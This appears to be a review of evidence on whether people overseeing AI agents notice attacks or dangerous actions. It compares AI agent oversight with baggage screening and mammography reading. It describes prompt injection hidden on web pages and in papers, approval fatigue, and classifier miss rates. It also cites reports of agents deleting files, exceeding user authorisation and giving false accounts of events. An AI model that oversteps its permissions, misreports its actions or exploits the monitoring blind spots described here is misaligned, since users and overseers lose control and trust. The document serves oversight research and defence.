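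Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that, besides watching the agent, they set limits on it in advance, planned the work with it and reviewed the work afterwards. A developer who never notices a planted instruction might still have prevented harm by denying the agent access to their email. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which agents performed better when people could step in during a task than when the agents worked alone. This evidence concerns how well agents complete their tasks and doesn't show that people who step in would recognise an attack.

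Searches of recent preprints found no experiment designed to test whether people supervising a running agent notice readable planted text. Among newer studies, the coding experiment from October 2026 comes closest. People worked with a live agent and could inspect everything it wrote, but the researchers had planted bugs rather than instructions. The email scenario in HAT-Lab had a live agent and a readable malicious message. The 9.3% figure for that scenario comes from about 60 people, and nobody asked them whether they had opened the message before the agent deleted it.

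## Permission prompts and other records from deployed AI agents

Companies that sell AI agents can observe far more people than a laboratory can, and can observe them in ordinary use. Their records mostly show how people answer permission prompts. A refusal shows that someone stopped an action, but not that they noticed anything wrong with the input that led to it.

### What a prompt shows and leaves out

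In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. It doesn't ask before reading a file in the folder where the user is working. If someone has planted an instruction in that file, the agent reads it without asking, and the user's first chance to object comes when the agent proposes an action.

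The prompt then shows a command, which may reveal little about what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains, which the user can't see without opening the script.

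Prompts are also frequent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval as the agent works, and that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

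### A dangerous command in an ordinary session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of whether people read these prompts. In auto mode, a classifier (a second AI model) reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and Anthropic wanted to know how it compared with people.

A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The vendor changed only the text, so nothing dangerous ran.

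Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six commands that the classifier would have allowed.

Most people in HAT-Lab couldn't see the planted content, whereas these testers could see the evidence in the box where they made their decision. With so many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. But the testers had no planted text to find, and anyone who refused may have thought the agent had made a mistake, rather than suspecting an attack.

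Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue and resembles the vigilance decrement. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how the vendor chose when to make the swap. The later group may have contained more people who click through prompts quickly, because they reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The case for fatigue is stronger if the vendor timed the swap at random by number of prompts.

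Ordinary users might do better or worse than the testers. The testers weren't working on their own code, and someone who thinks an environment is disposable has less reason to refuse a destructive command. Users with real files to lose might read more carefully. But people who know they are in a study often try harder, and ordinary users may pay less attention after answering thousands of prompts over months.

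Anthropic was also using the trial to justify making auto mode the default for many customers, which it did a week later. The company didn't publish the commands or any reasons the testers gave for approving them. Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. Those claims rest on 720 attack attempts by an outside company, none of which succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. That evaluation included no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have done better or worse.

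### False alarms

To judge the testers properly, one would need to know how often they refused ordinary prompts, and Anthropic doesn't report that.

The closest available figure is the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse. If the testers refused ordinary prompts equally often, their d′ was about 0.78 and their criterion about 1.49, which would mean they were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and very reluctant to refuse. With a neutral criterion, the same people would have caught about 65% of the dangerous commands but refused about 35% of the ordinary ones, which would make an agent almost unusable. These estimates are rough because they combine two groups of people and treat every refusal by a user as a false alarm.

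Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives better figures for the classifier, which has two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage rechecks whatever the filter flags.

| Actions tested | Number | Error rate, fast filter alone | Error rate, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
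| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. It may also be too low because the test couldn't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or the company had flagged it later.

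These results are for the March version of the classifier. Anthropic strengthened it afterwards, so the 0.4% may not apply to the version that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reports that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions but doesn't say how many of those blocks were mistakes.

If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would mean that the classifier wrongly blocked about 40 actions for each dangerous one it checked. Most of these errors cause little disruption, because the agent usually finds another way to continue. The classifier returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

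In the March post, Anthropic also made a more modest claim about how the classifier compares with people, writing that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The August trial doesn't contradict this, because it compared the classifier with typical testers rather than careful ones.

### What approval rates can show

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click through without reading. That may be true, but the rate alone is weak evidence. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, which is more than users approve now.

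Users approve only 61% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so people using the same product do reject some of what it proposes. A plan in plain language is probably easier to judge than a command. But people also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring a different method or remembering another requirement. Most of those choices are settled by the time the agent asks to run a particular test. The gap between 97% and 61% therefore doesn't measure how much more carefully people read plans.

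Users' settings are better evidence that many want fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic says 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed programs that can run almost any code, which is nearly as permissive. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

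In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Users who choose "Always Allow" to dismiss one prompt may miss many later ones, so their attention to prompts often makes no difference.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with ones that used auto mode. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live business database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked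 for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

Nobody assigned users to a mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and the August announcement still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If users follow that advice, manual sessions have more opportunities for serious damage, regardless of who checks the actions.

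The percentages also depend on which sessions Anthropic flagged. Suppose it flagged 1,000 of 10,000 manual sessions and found serious harm in 63, then flagged 2,500 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions and found it in 60. The shares of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although harm was almost equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions behind its percentages. The comparison is compatible with auto mode being safer, but the trial with the swapped prompt is much stronger evidence.

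### Evidence from outside Anthropic

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. About half of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews.

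Over the same months, approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is better. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of the quality of their code, so the pattern is consistent with approval fatigue but could also reflect better code.

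Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a three-hour deadline.

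About 77% of survey respondents said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did when a request was unexpected. Yet most testers in Anthropic's trial approved a plainly dangerous command. The samples differ, but self-reports probably overstate how carefully people check, as Salerno and colleagues themselves suspect. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When the agent overreached, a person had usually given explicit approval.

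Users who refuse a permission prompt can't always tell whether the agent has complied. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee didn't know whether the new approach avoided the actions they had refused.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The reports included 158 incidents of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. Failures in human review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the permission prompt hadn't given them enough information to decide, with some reports in both groups.

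Planted instructions played a part in only 21 of the 290 reports, so the collection is mainly evidence about ordinary agent errors. But an overseer sees much the same prompt whether an agent is mistaken or following an attacker's instructions. In one case, a user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Among the reports that made clear when users noticed the harm, 83% said they noticed immediately, 10% later and 8% never. These figures concern damage that had already happened, and full recovery was impossible in 40% of the cases with a known outcome. The agent's own account often didn't help users notice. In 68% of the cases where the reports described its reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account of events.

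### Planted instructions on public web pages

Permission prompts and file damage come late in the chain of events. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a web measurement study from April 2026, examines whether people could have seen the planted instructions in the first place. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive, together with results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, for almost 4,000 typical phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. After they checked the matches to exclude articles and tutorials on the subject, 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages remained.

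In January 2026, they opened the pages whose instructions were in the main content to see what a visitor would see.

| Where the instruction was | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| In data that browsers don't show on the page | 10,779 | 70.1% |
| In the page's content, but hidden from view | 2,703 | 17.6% |
| In the page's content and visible | 236 | 1.5% |
| No longer on the page | 1,583 | 10.3% |
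| On a page that wouldn't load | 86 | 0.6% |

Even if every instruction in the last two rows had once been visible, a person could have seen at most about 12% of the total, and the true figure is probably closer to 2%. The rest would not have been visible to a person reading the page, however attentive they were.

The definition of "hidden" was fairly broad. It included text whose contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text, although people with good eyesight can read some text below that limit. It also included text outside the visible part of the window, which a visitor might reach by scrolling. The count of 236 visible instructions may therefore be somewhat too low. Most of those instructions were near the top left of the page, where a reader would probably look.

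Few of the instructions seem intended to rob an agent's user. Website operators had placed 78% of them on their own sites, often to disrupt or identify AI systems that collect data. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers, and only 13 instructions tried to extract confidential information. Attackers with more to gain might hide their instructions better or phrase them in ways the search would miss. Khodayari and colleagues also point out that a site can show planted text only to AI agents, which would keep it out of the archive.

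About two thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already had a planted instruction in that copy. Many site owners had put the text there deliberately, so this doesn't show that people had overlooked it for a year.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions in papers to obtain favourable reviews from AI systems. Nikkei found 17 of these papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal publication. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to AI Incident Database's *'Positive review only'* (2025). The Decoder's *Researchers hide prompts in scientific papers to sway AI-powered peer review* reports that the instructions were in white text on a white background, often in tiny type. In one paper, a reader could see the instruction only by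 highlighting the text or using a dark background.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) confirmed the report and found 18 papers by searching arXiv for phrases such as "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW". The search worked because the authors had copied one another. Seven papers used exactly the same wording, and the rest fell into a few similar patterns. The search could easily have missed an instruction that an author had worded independently.

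Journalists and a researcher who used a search engine found these instructions, and Lin's account mentions no peer reviewer who found one by reading a paper. This is little evidence of how attentive reviewers were, since the text was invisible on an ordinary page. A reviewer might have seen the extra sentence when pasting the paper's text into a chatbot, but probably not when uploading the file.

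One author planned to withdraw a paper, and another defended the instruction as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin doubts that defence, because a trap would work just as well with an instruction that didn't benefit the author. Lin also regards the 18 papers as a minimum, because the searches would miss any instruction that an author included in the confidential version sent to reviewers but removed before posting the paper publicly.

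### Why incident reports can't give a detection rate

Incident reports don't show how many manipulated inputs people encountered, so nobody can calculate a hit rate from them. The number of reports depends on

reports = manipulated inputs × share noticed × share of those reported

The number of reports alone doesn't show what share of manipulated inputs people notice. A hundred reports could come from 200 manipulated inputs if people noticed half and reported all of those, or from 10,000 if they noticed a tenth and reported a tenth of those.

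The missing cases also bias the reports in both directions. A user who never learns that an agent leaked a password has nothing to report, which is partly why 83% of the users in Zhong and colleagues' collection seem to have noticed harm at once. The 8% who never noticed are in the collection only because security researchers reported those cases. A user who refuses a strange command and goes back to work has detected the problem, but probably won't write about it either. People also don't usually publish their false alarms.

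Reports can still show that an attack or a failure is possible, and their details often show what was on the person's screen. But measuring how often people notice requires knowing about the cases that everyone missed. Anthropic's vendor knew about them because it had planted the dangerous commands itself.

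## Changes tested in radiology and security screening

Airports also test baggage screeners every day with threat image projection (TIP). This software inserts fictitious weapons into the X-ray images a screener is examining, then immediately shows whether the screener caught them. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports that airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags.

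### How threat image projection works

The European Union's aviation security rules, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), allow the software either to add a picture of a threat to the X-ray of a passenger's real bag or to show a ready-made X-ray of a whole bag with a threat inside. If it shows whole bags, the screener must not be able to see the bags going into the machine, because otherwise they could tell that one of the bags on the screen didn't exist.

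The January 2020 text of the regulation does not allow any warning to the screener that a fictitious threat is coming. A message appears after the screener catches or misses a fictitious threat, or flags a bag without one. The message stays on the screen until the screener clears it. The system must be able to store each screener's results for at least a year.

Screeners see no message when they correctly pass an ordinary bag. This may be an advantage, since Caruso and colleagues found that constant feedback seems to strengthen the low-prevalence effect.

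### Planted threats as a measurement

Buser analysed four years of data from one European airport, covering 1.2 million fictitious threats and 728 screeners. To see how reliable the scores were, she split each screener's results into two sets and checked how well they agreed. With about 100 threats per screener, reliability reached 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That is enough for a first indication of who is struggling, but Buser recommends at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining.

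The number of threats needed follows from the Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted the airport's data well:

new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the present reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 requires a k of about 1.7, or roughly 170 threats. This airport added threats to 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to examine about 5,900 bags to produce one dependable score.

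The scores also became less informative over time. In the first six months, 92 threats were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but by the eighth six-month period it took 205. Average hit rates had risen, which left less room for differences between screeners. Buser recommends replacing some of the images regularly, for example 10% a year, so that screeners don't learn the collection.

The airport also ran 1,194 covert tests in which testers carried real objects. Screeners who caught more fictitious threats were more likely to catch these objects too. On average, screeners caught 79.5% of them, a lower rate than for fictitious threats. One reason may be that screeners sometimes notice that an inserted image looks artificial instead of recognizing the weapon. Buser cites a study in which about a third of inserted images seemed unrealistic.

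TIP scores are only hit rates, so a screener can also improve them by sending more harmless bags for a search.

### Planted threats as training

TIP may also teach screeners what threats look like. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out that real threats are too rare to give screeners much feedback, and suggests that frequent feedback could improve detection partly by motivating them.

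However, people may learn to spot only threats similar to those they practised on. In an experiment described in Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*, 16 young adults practised finding knives in X-rayed luggage. They became more efficient, but the improvement didn't carry over to new images with knives of different sizes. The group was small and had no professional experience, but the result is a reason to doubt that practising on known threats prepares screeners for unfamiliar ones.

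### Planted threats as a way to make targets seem common

The third possible benefit of TIP is that it could reduce the low-prevalence effect. If people miss rare targets because they don't expect them, adding fictitious ones should help. But at TIP's usual rate of 1% to 4%, targets are still rare by laboratory standards, and Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed many tools at 2%. TIP probably helps most where real threats almost never occur, but even there it is unlikely to make people as accurate as they are with common targets.

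*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested much higher rates of probe trials. In its first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and one ordinary display in ten contained a T. For one block of 250 displays, the researchers added 50 more with feedback, either scattered throughout or grouped in the middle. Both arrangements raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. However, students had 20% more displays to search and took about a quarter of a second longer to decide that a T was absent.

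The researchers see this as better sensitivity, but with so few false alarms, a looser criterion would have been hard to detect. An eye-tracking version with 32 participants gives a clearer idea of what changed. Participants found 76% of the targets with the extra displays and 68% without them. With the extra displays, they looked first at items that resembled the target they had seen most often in those displays, and the share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. They didn't inspect more items before giving up, and they were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it.

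Another experiment, in which students searched for both Ts and Os, showed a drawback of this mechanism. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, the students found more of that letter but no more of the other.

### Short bursts of frequent targets

A supervisor could give staff an occasional batch in which targets are common, instead of scattering the extra targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment by Wolfe's group in which people searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a threat. Ten bursts of 40 bags interrupted the search. Half the bags in each burst contained a threat, and people learned after each bag whether they had been right.

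With the bursts, people missed rare threats no more often than frequent ones. But false alarms rose, so sensitivity stayed about the same. The bursts also added 400 bags to a workload of 1,000.

Two later studies had better results. Specialists who screen cells for cervical cancer and newly trained airport officers became more willing to report targets after a burst of frequent targets, and their sensitivity also improved. Hopkin explains in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the officers' improvement lasted into the next set of bags, where threats were rare again. It may not last much longer, since Chen and Howe cite evidence that the effect wears off over a few dozen items.

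Chen and Howe also asked whether planted targets are a better use of staff time than a second reader. In one condition, two people searched each image and a reviewer settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and staff used the time saved to search extra images that all contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. A reviewer then checked everything the searcher flagged, and a second reviewer checked whatever the first rejected.

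With simulated tumours, the planted targets probably raised the hit rate, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Sensitivity was no better than with two searchers. An easier version with letters showed weak signs of improvement. Only seven pairs of searchers took part in each version, and none had medical training, but Chen and Howe considered the false alarms serious enough to advise against a trial in hospitals.

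Experimenters have also changed people's expectations with false feedback. According to Caruso and colleagues, Schwark and colleagues told searchers they had missed targets on some displays where they had correctly reported none. The searchers then became more willing to report targets and found more of the rare ones. In a simulated mammogram task, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too willing to report cancer. Employers would struggle to use this method for long, because staff who discovered the deception would have reason to distrust all later feedback.

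### Time limits, breaks and rotation

Limits on screen time address the vigilance decrement. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, people who screen cabin baggage should normally review an uninterrupted flow of images for no more than 20 minutes at a time. They should then spend at least 10 minutes on a break or another job, such as searching bags by hand.

The rule means that screeners spend at most two thirds of their time on images. The share is lower at airports where they work in a remote room, because they lose time walking to and from the checkpoint. Buser thinks the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, but her source is a conversation with an airport security expert.

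Buser's own research gives little support for limiting continuous screening to exactly 20 minutes. In a laboratory experiment, 71 professional screeners examined X-ray images for an hour, some without stopping and others with a 10-minute break every 20 minutes. The breaks made no detectable difference to hits, false alarms or sensitivity, but screeners who worked without them reported more distress.

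Every screener did the test twice, once with threats in one of every eight bags and once with threats in half. After the first 20 minutes, they had become less willing to flag bags when threats were rarer and more willing when threats were common. This looks more like learning how often threats occur than fatigue, which would explain why rest didn't prevent the change.

At least an eighth of the bags in that experiment contained a threat, so Buser also ran a four-month study at a working airport. Twenty-two screeners could work for up to an hour at a time but stop whenever they felt tired, and on average they stopped after about 35 minutes. Their hit rate on fictitious threats fell over a session only when they examined images quickly. In an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, the hit rate also fell only at a fast pace, by two percentage points over sessions of up to 30 minutes.

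Tired screeners could drop out of the longer sessions, so these results look better than those from a compulsory hour would. Buser suggests extending sessions to only 30 or 40 minutes. Differences between screeners accounted for 9.9% of the variation in hits, while time, pace and the other measured conditions together accounted for 1.8%. A single time limit may therefore suit few screeners.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that breast-screening readers mostly got better as they worked through a batch, perhaps partly because they decide how long to spend on each image. This is a further reason not to assume that performance drops sharply after 20 minutes.

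### A second reader

A second person examining the same image can catch a miss whatever its cause, unless both make the same mistake. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes double reading, with a third reader to settle disagreements, as the European standard. In the United States, one reader is the norm.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms, each read by two people who did not know each other's verdicts. A recall means calling a woman back for more tests. The last two rows of the table come from subtracting the number of cancers from the number of recalls.

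| | First reader | Added by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 |
| Women recalled who didn't have cancer | 2,312 | 530 |
| False alarms for each cancer found | 3.8 | 6.5 |

The second reader increased the number of cancers found by 13% and raised the share of women recalled from 3.0% to 3.6%. Each additional cancer took about 1,200 extra readings. Both hits and false alarms increased, as one would expect when more people can raise an alarm. The table can't show how many cancers both readers missed.

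That number depends on how similar their errors are. If each reader missed 30% of cancers independently, both would miss only 9%, but if they always missed the same ones, the second reading would add nothing. The laboratory evidence is mixed. In one experiment by Wolfe's group, when one searcher missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too. In *Errors in visual search*, Li and colleagues found that misses of clearly visible targets were almost entirely random, whereas people missed faint targets more consistently. A second look should therefore help more with clearly visible text that someone overlooked than with text that is hard to see.

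### Knowing the first reader's verdict

A second reader who knows the first reader's decision may not judge independently. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* examined this with data from more than 1.1 million women at 43 English screening centres. When the first reader had recalled a woman for tests, the second was more likely to do the same if they could see that decision. A third reader would have reviewed any disagreement, so this agreement could mean a woman was recalled without that check.

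When the second reader couldn't see the first reader's verdict, the odds of recall were about 8% lower, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer, compared with 20.6% when the verdict was visible. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites earlier research in which readers who couldn't see each other's decisions recalled more women and found more cancers. Arbitration may explain some of the difference from those earlier results, since the English centres sent every disagreement to a third reader. British systems also let second readers look up the first verdict, so their independence depends partly on whether they choose to look.

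### AI that decides who needs two readers

Double reading is expensive because most mammograms are normal. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could direct the second reader to the mammograms that most needed one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard double reading or to a system in which AI sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

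In mammography screening, AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners, reports that screening caught 81% of cancers in the AI group and 74% in the other group, with false-positive rates of 1.5% and 1.4%. This is the best result of any change covered here, because detection rose and workload fell while the false-positive rate barely changed.

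Those percentages count a cancer as missed if it appeared between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, or about 82 and 93 women. Chance could explain a difference of 11, so the trial shows that AI support was no worse on this measure but doesn't establish that it was better. Screening found roughly 80 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the extra cancers might have taken more than two years to cause symptoms.

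The trial can't separate the benefit of sending mammograms to the right number of readers from the benefit of the AI's help with detection. It also tested ordinary images, not manipulated ones. If someone altered a mammogram so that the AI rated it as harmless, the system might assign it only one reader, so the manipulation would also weaken the human check.

### Checklists and guided search

A checklist is meant for people who could recognise an abnormality but miss it because they aren't thinking about it. The closest evidence is an experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which most radiologists looking for nodules overlooked a breast mass, while those given a list of abnormalities almost never missed it. The experiment didn't test adding a checklist to normal work, and the list could help only because someone had put the right conditions on it.

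Structured search tries to make people cover the whole image, whatever they are looking for. People have a poor memory for where they have looked. According to *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, after three seconds with a scene, people marked the places they had looked at no more accurately than if they had guessed. As the paper's title indicates, tracking people's eyes and showing them the areas they had missed did not help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites two studies in which such feedback made searches no more thorough and left the low-prevalence effect unchanged.

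### Computer-aided marks

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas of a mammogram for the radiologist to inspect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* presents the software as a way to help people find cancers that appear in fewer than 1% of cases. A mark should mainly help people who would otherwise never look where the cancer is.

The danger is that people will overlook what the software leaves unmarked. For example, when readers in Yan Chen's British study could see the AI's marks, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed. One explanation, from Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, is that a relevant mark can lead people to stop searching too soon. The form of the advice also makes a difference. *The message matters* found that changing the software's yes-or-no recommendations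 affected how many rare cancers people detected.

Software that highlights suspicious text for an overseer of an AI system could have the same drawback. An attacker who knew what it highlighted could add harmless text that it would highlight and put the real instruction elsewhere. None of these studies tested that, but their results suggest that some readers would stop searching after reading the highlighted text.

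### Remedies that failed

Researchers have tried several other ways to reduce misses of rare targets. The table lists attempts reviewed in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Making people wait before they could answer | The low-prevalence effect remained |
| Showing half the items at a time | The effect remained |
| Filming people while they searched | People found more targets overall, but the effect remained |
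| Asking which item looked most like the target | The effect disappeared, but people picked out an item in every display |
| Asking the same question, then whether that item really was a target | The effect returned |

Filming is more useful than its place in the table suggests. It didn't close the gap between rare and common targets, but people found more of both, which matters to an organisation that wants to prevent harm. The last two rows show that the trade-off between hits and false alarms is hard to avoid. When people had to choose an item, they often chose the right one, but when they could say "no", they became reluctant to report it.

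### Remedies that need a known target

Wolfe's group also tried using decoys to raise the number of targets, as Chen and Howe describe. Frequent tools helped people find a rare tool. But when the frequent target was a water bottle, which appeared in 44% of displays, people missed just as many of the guns, which appeared in 1%. Planted targets apparently have to belong to the same category as the real ones, but they don't have to match exactly, since different knives and guns helped in the burst experiment.

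TIP needs a collection of known threats, and a checklist needs someone to write down what to look for. Computer-aided marks have a similar limit if the software can recognise only the kinds of abnormality its makers anticipated. All three could therefore prepare overseers well for known manipulations without helping them notice new kinds.

Breaks, filming and a second reader don't require anyone to know the target in advance. Of the three, only adding a second reader has evidence of extra detections from tens of thousands of real cases. But the second radiologist in those cases knew what cancer looks like and was searching for it, so the 82 additional cancers don't show that a second person would notice something neither reader had reason to expect.

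## Designing human checks on AI systems

In Anthropic's trial with swapped permission prompts, having a person check the agent's actions in addition to the company's classifier would have added almost no protection. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed. If either could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

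When either of two checks can stop an action,

combined hit rate = h + (1 − h) × m

where h is the first check's hit rate and m is the second check's hit rate on the items the first one missed. Testers refused 13.6% of all the commands. At that rate they would have refused about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, for a combined total of about 953. In fact they refused 5.2% of those misses, compared with 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked.

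If the commands were independent, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100. If a few commands accounted for most of the classifier's misses, the gap could be due to something peculiar about those commands.

The likely explanation is that people and the classifier have some of the same blind spots. A command that openly deletes a database would alarm anyone, but people and the classifier may both miss a harmful command that runs an ordinary-looking script. Two checks are less likely to miss the same things if they use different evidence. For example, one could examine the command while the other compares the page the agent has just read with the user's request.

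A second check can only catch what the first one missed, even if the two share no blind spots. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have added 1.5 percentage points to the classifier's hit rate, not 13.6. A careful reviewer who caught half of the classifier's misses would have raised the total caught to 995 (94.5%). In either case, people would have had to read every command, and they would have refused some harmless ones.

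### When the person has the last word

A common alternative is to have the machine screen actions and refer suspicious ones to a person. This can lower the hit rate, because the person may approve what the machine would have blocked. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If the classifier had referred these commands to the testers instead of blocking them, and the testers had answered as they did in the trial, the system would have stopped only 137 of the 1,053 commands.

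People might read more carefully if they saw fewer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven overreached, for example by reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

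One group approved or refused every action. People in a second group were sent only ten actions, including all seven that overreached, because an AI model had already let eight others through. A third group wrote rules in advance. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| | Person decided every action | Model screened first | Person set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
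| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreaching actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The model flagged every overreaching action, but people approved nearly half of them. Screening saved some time but didn't make people more careful with the remaining prompts. It also raised the share of prompts that overreached from 39% to 70%, which might have been expected to make people more likely to refuse. The prompts had the same wording in both groups, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the model also explained why it flagged an action.

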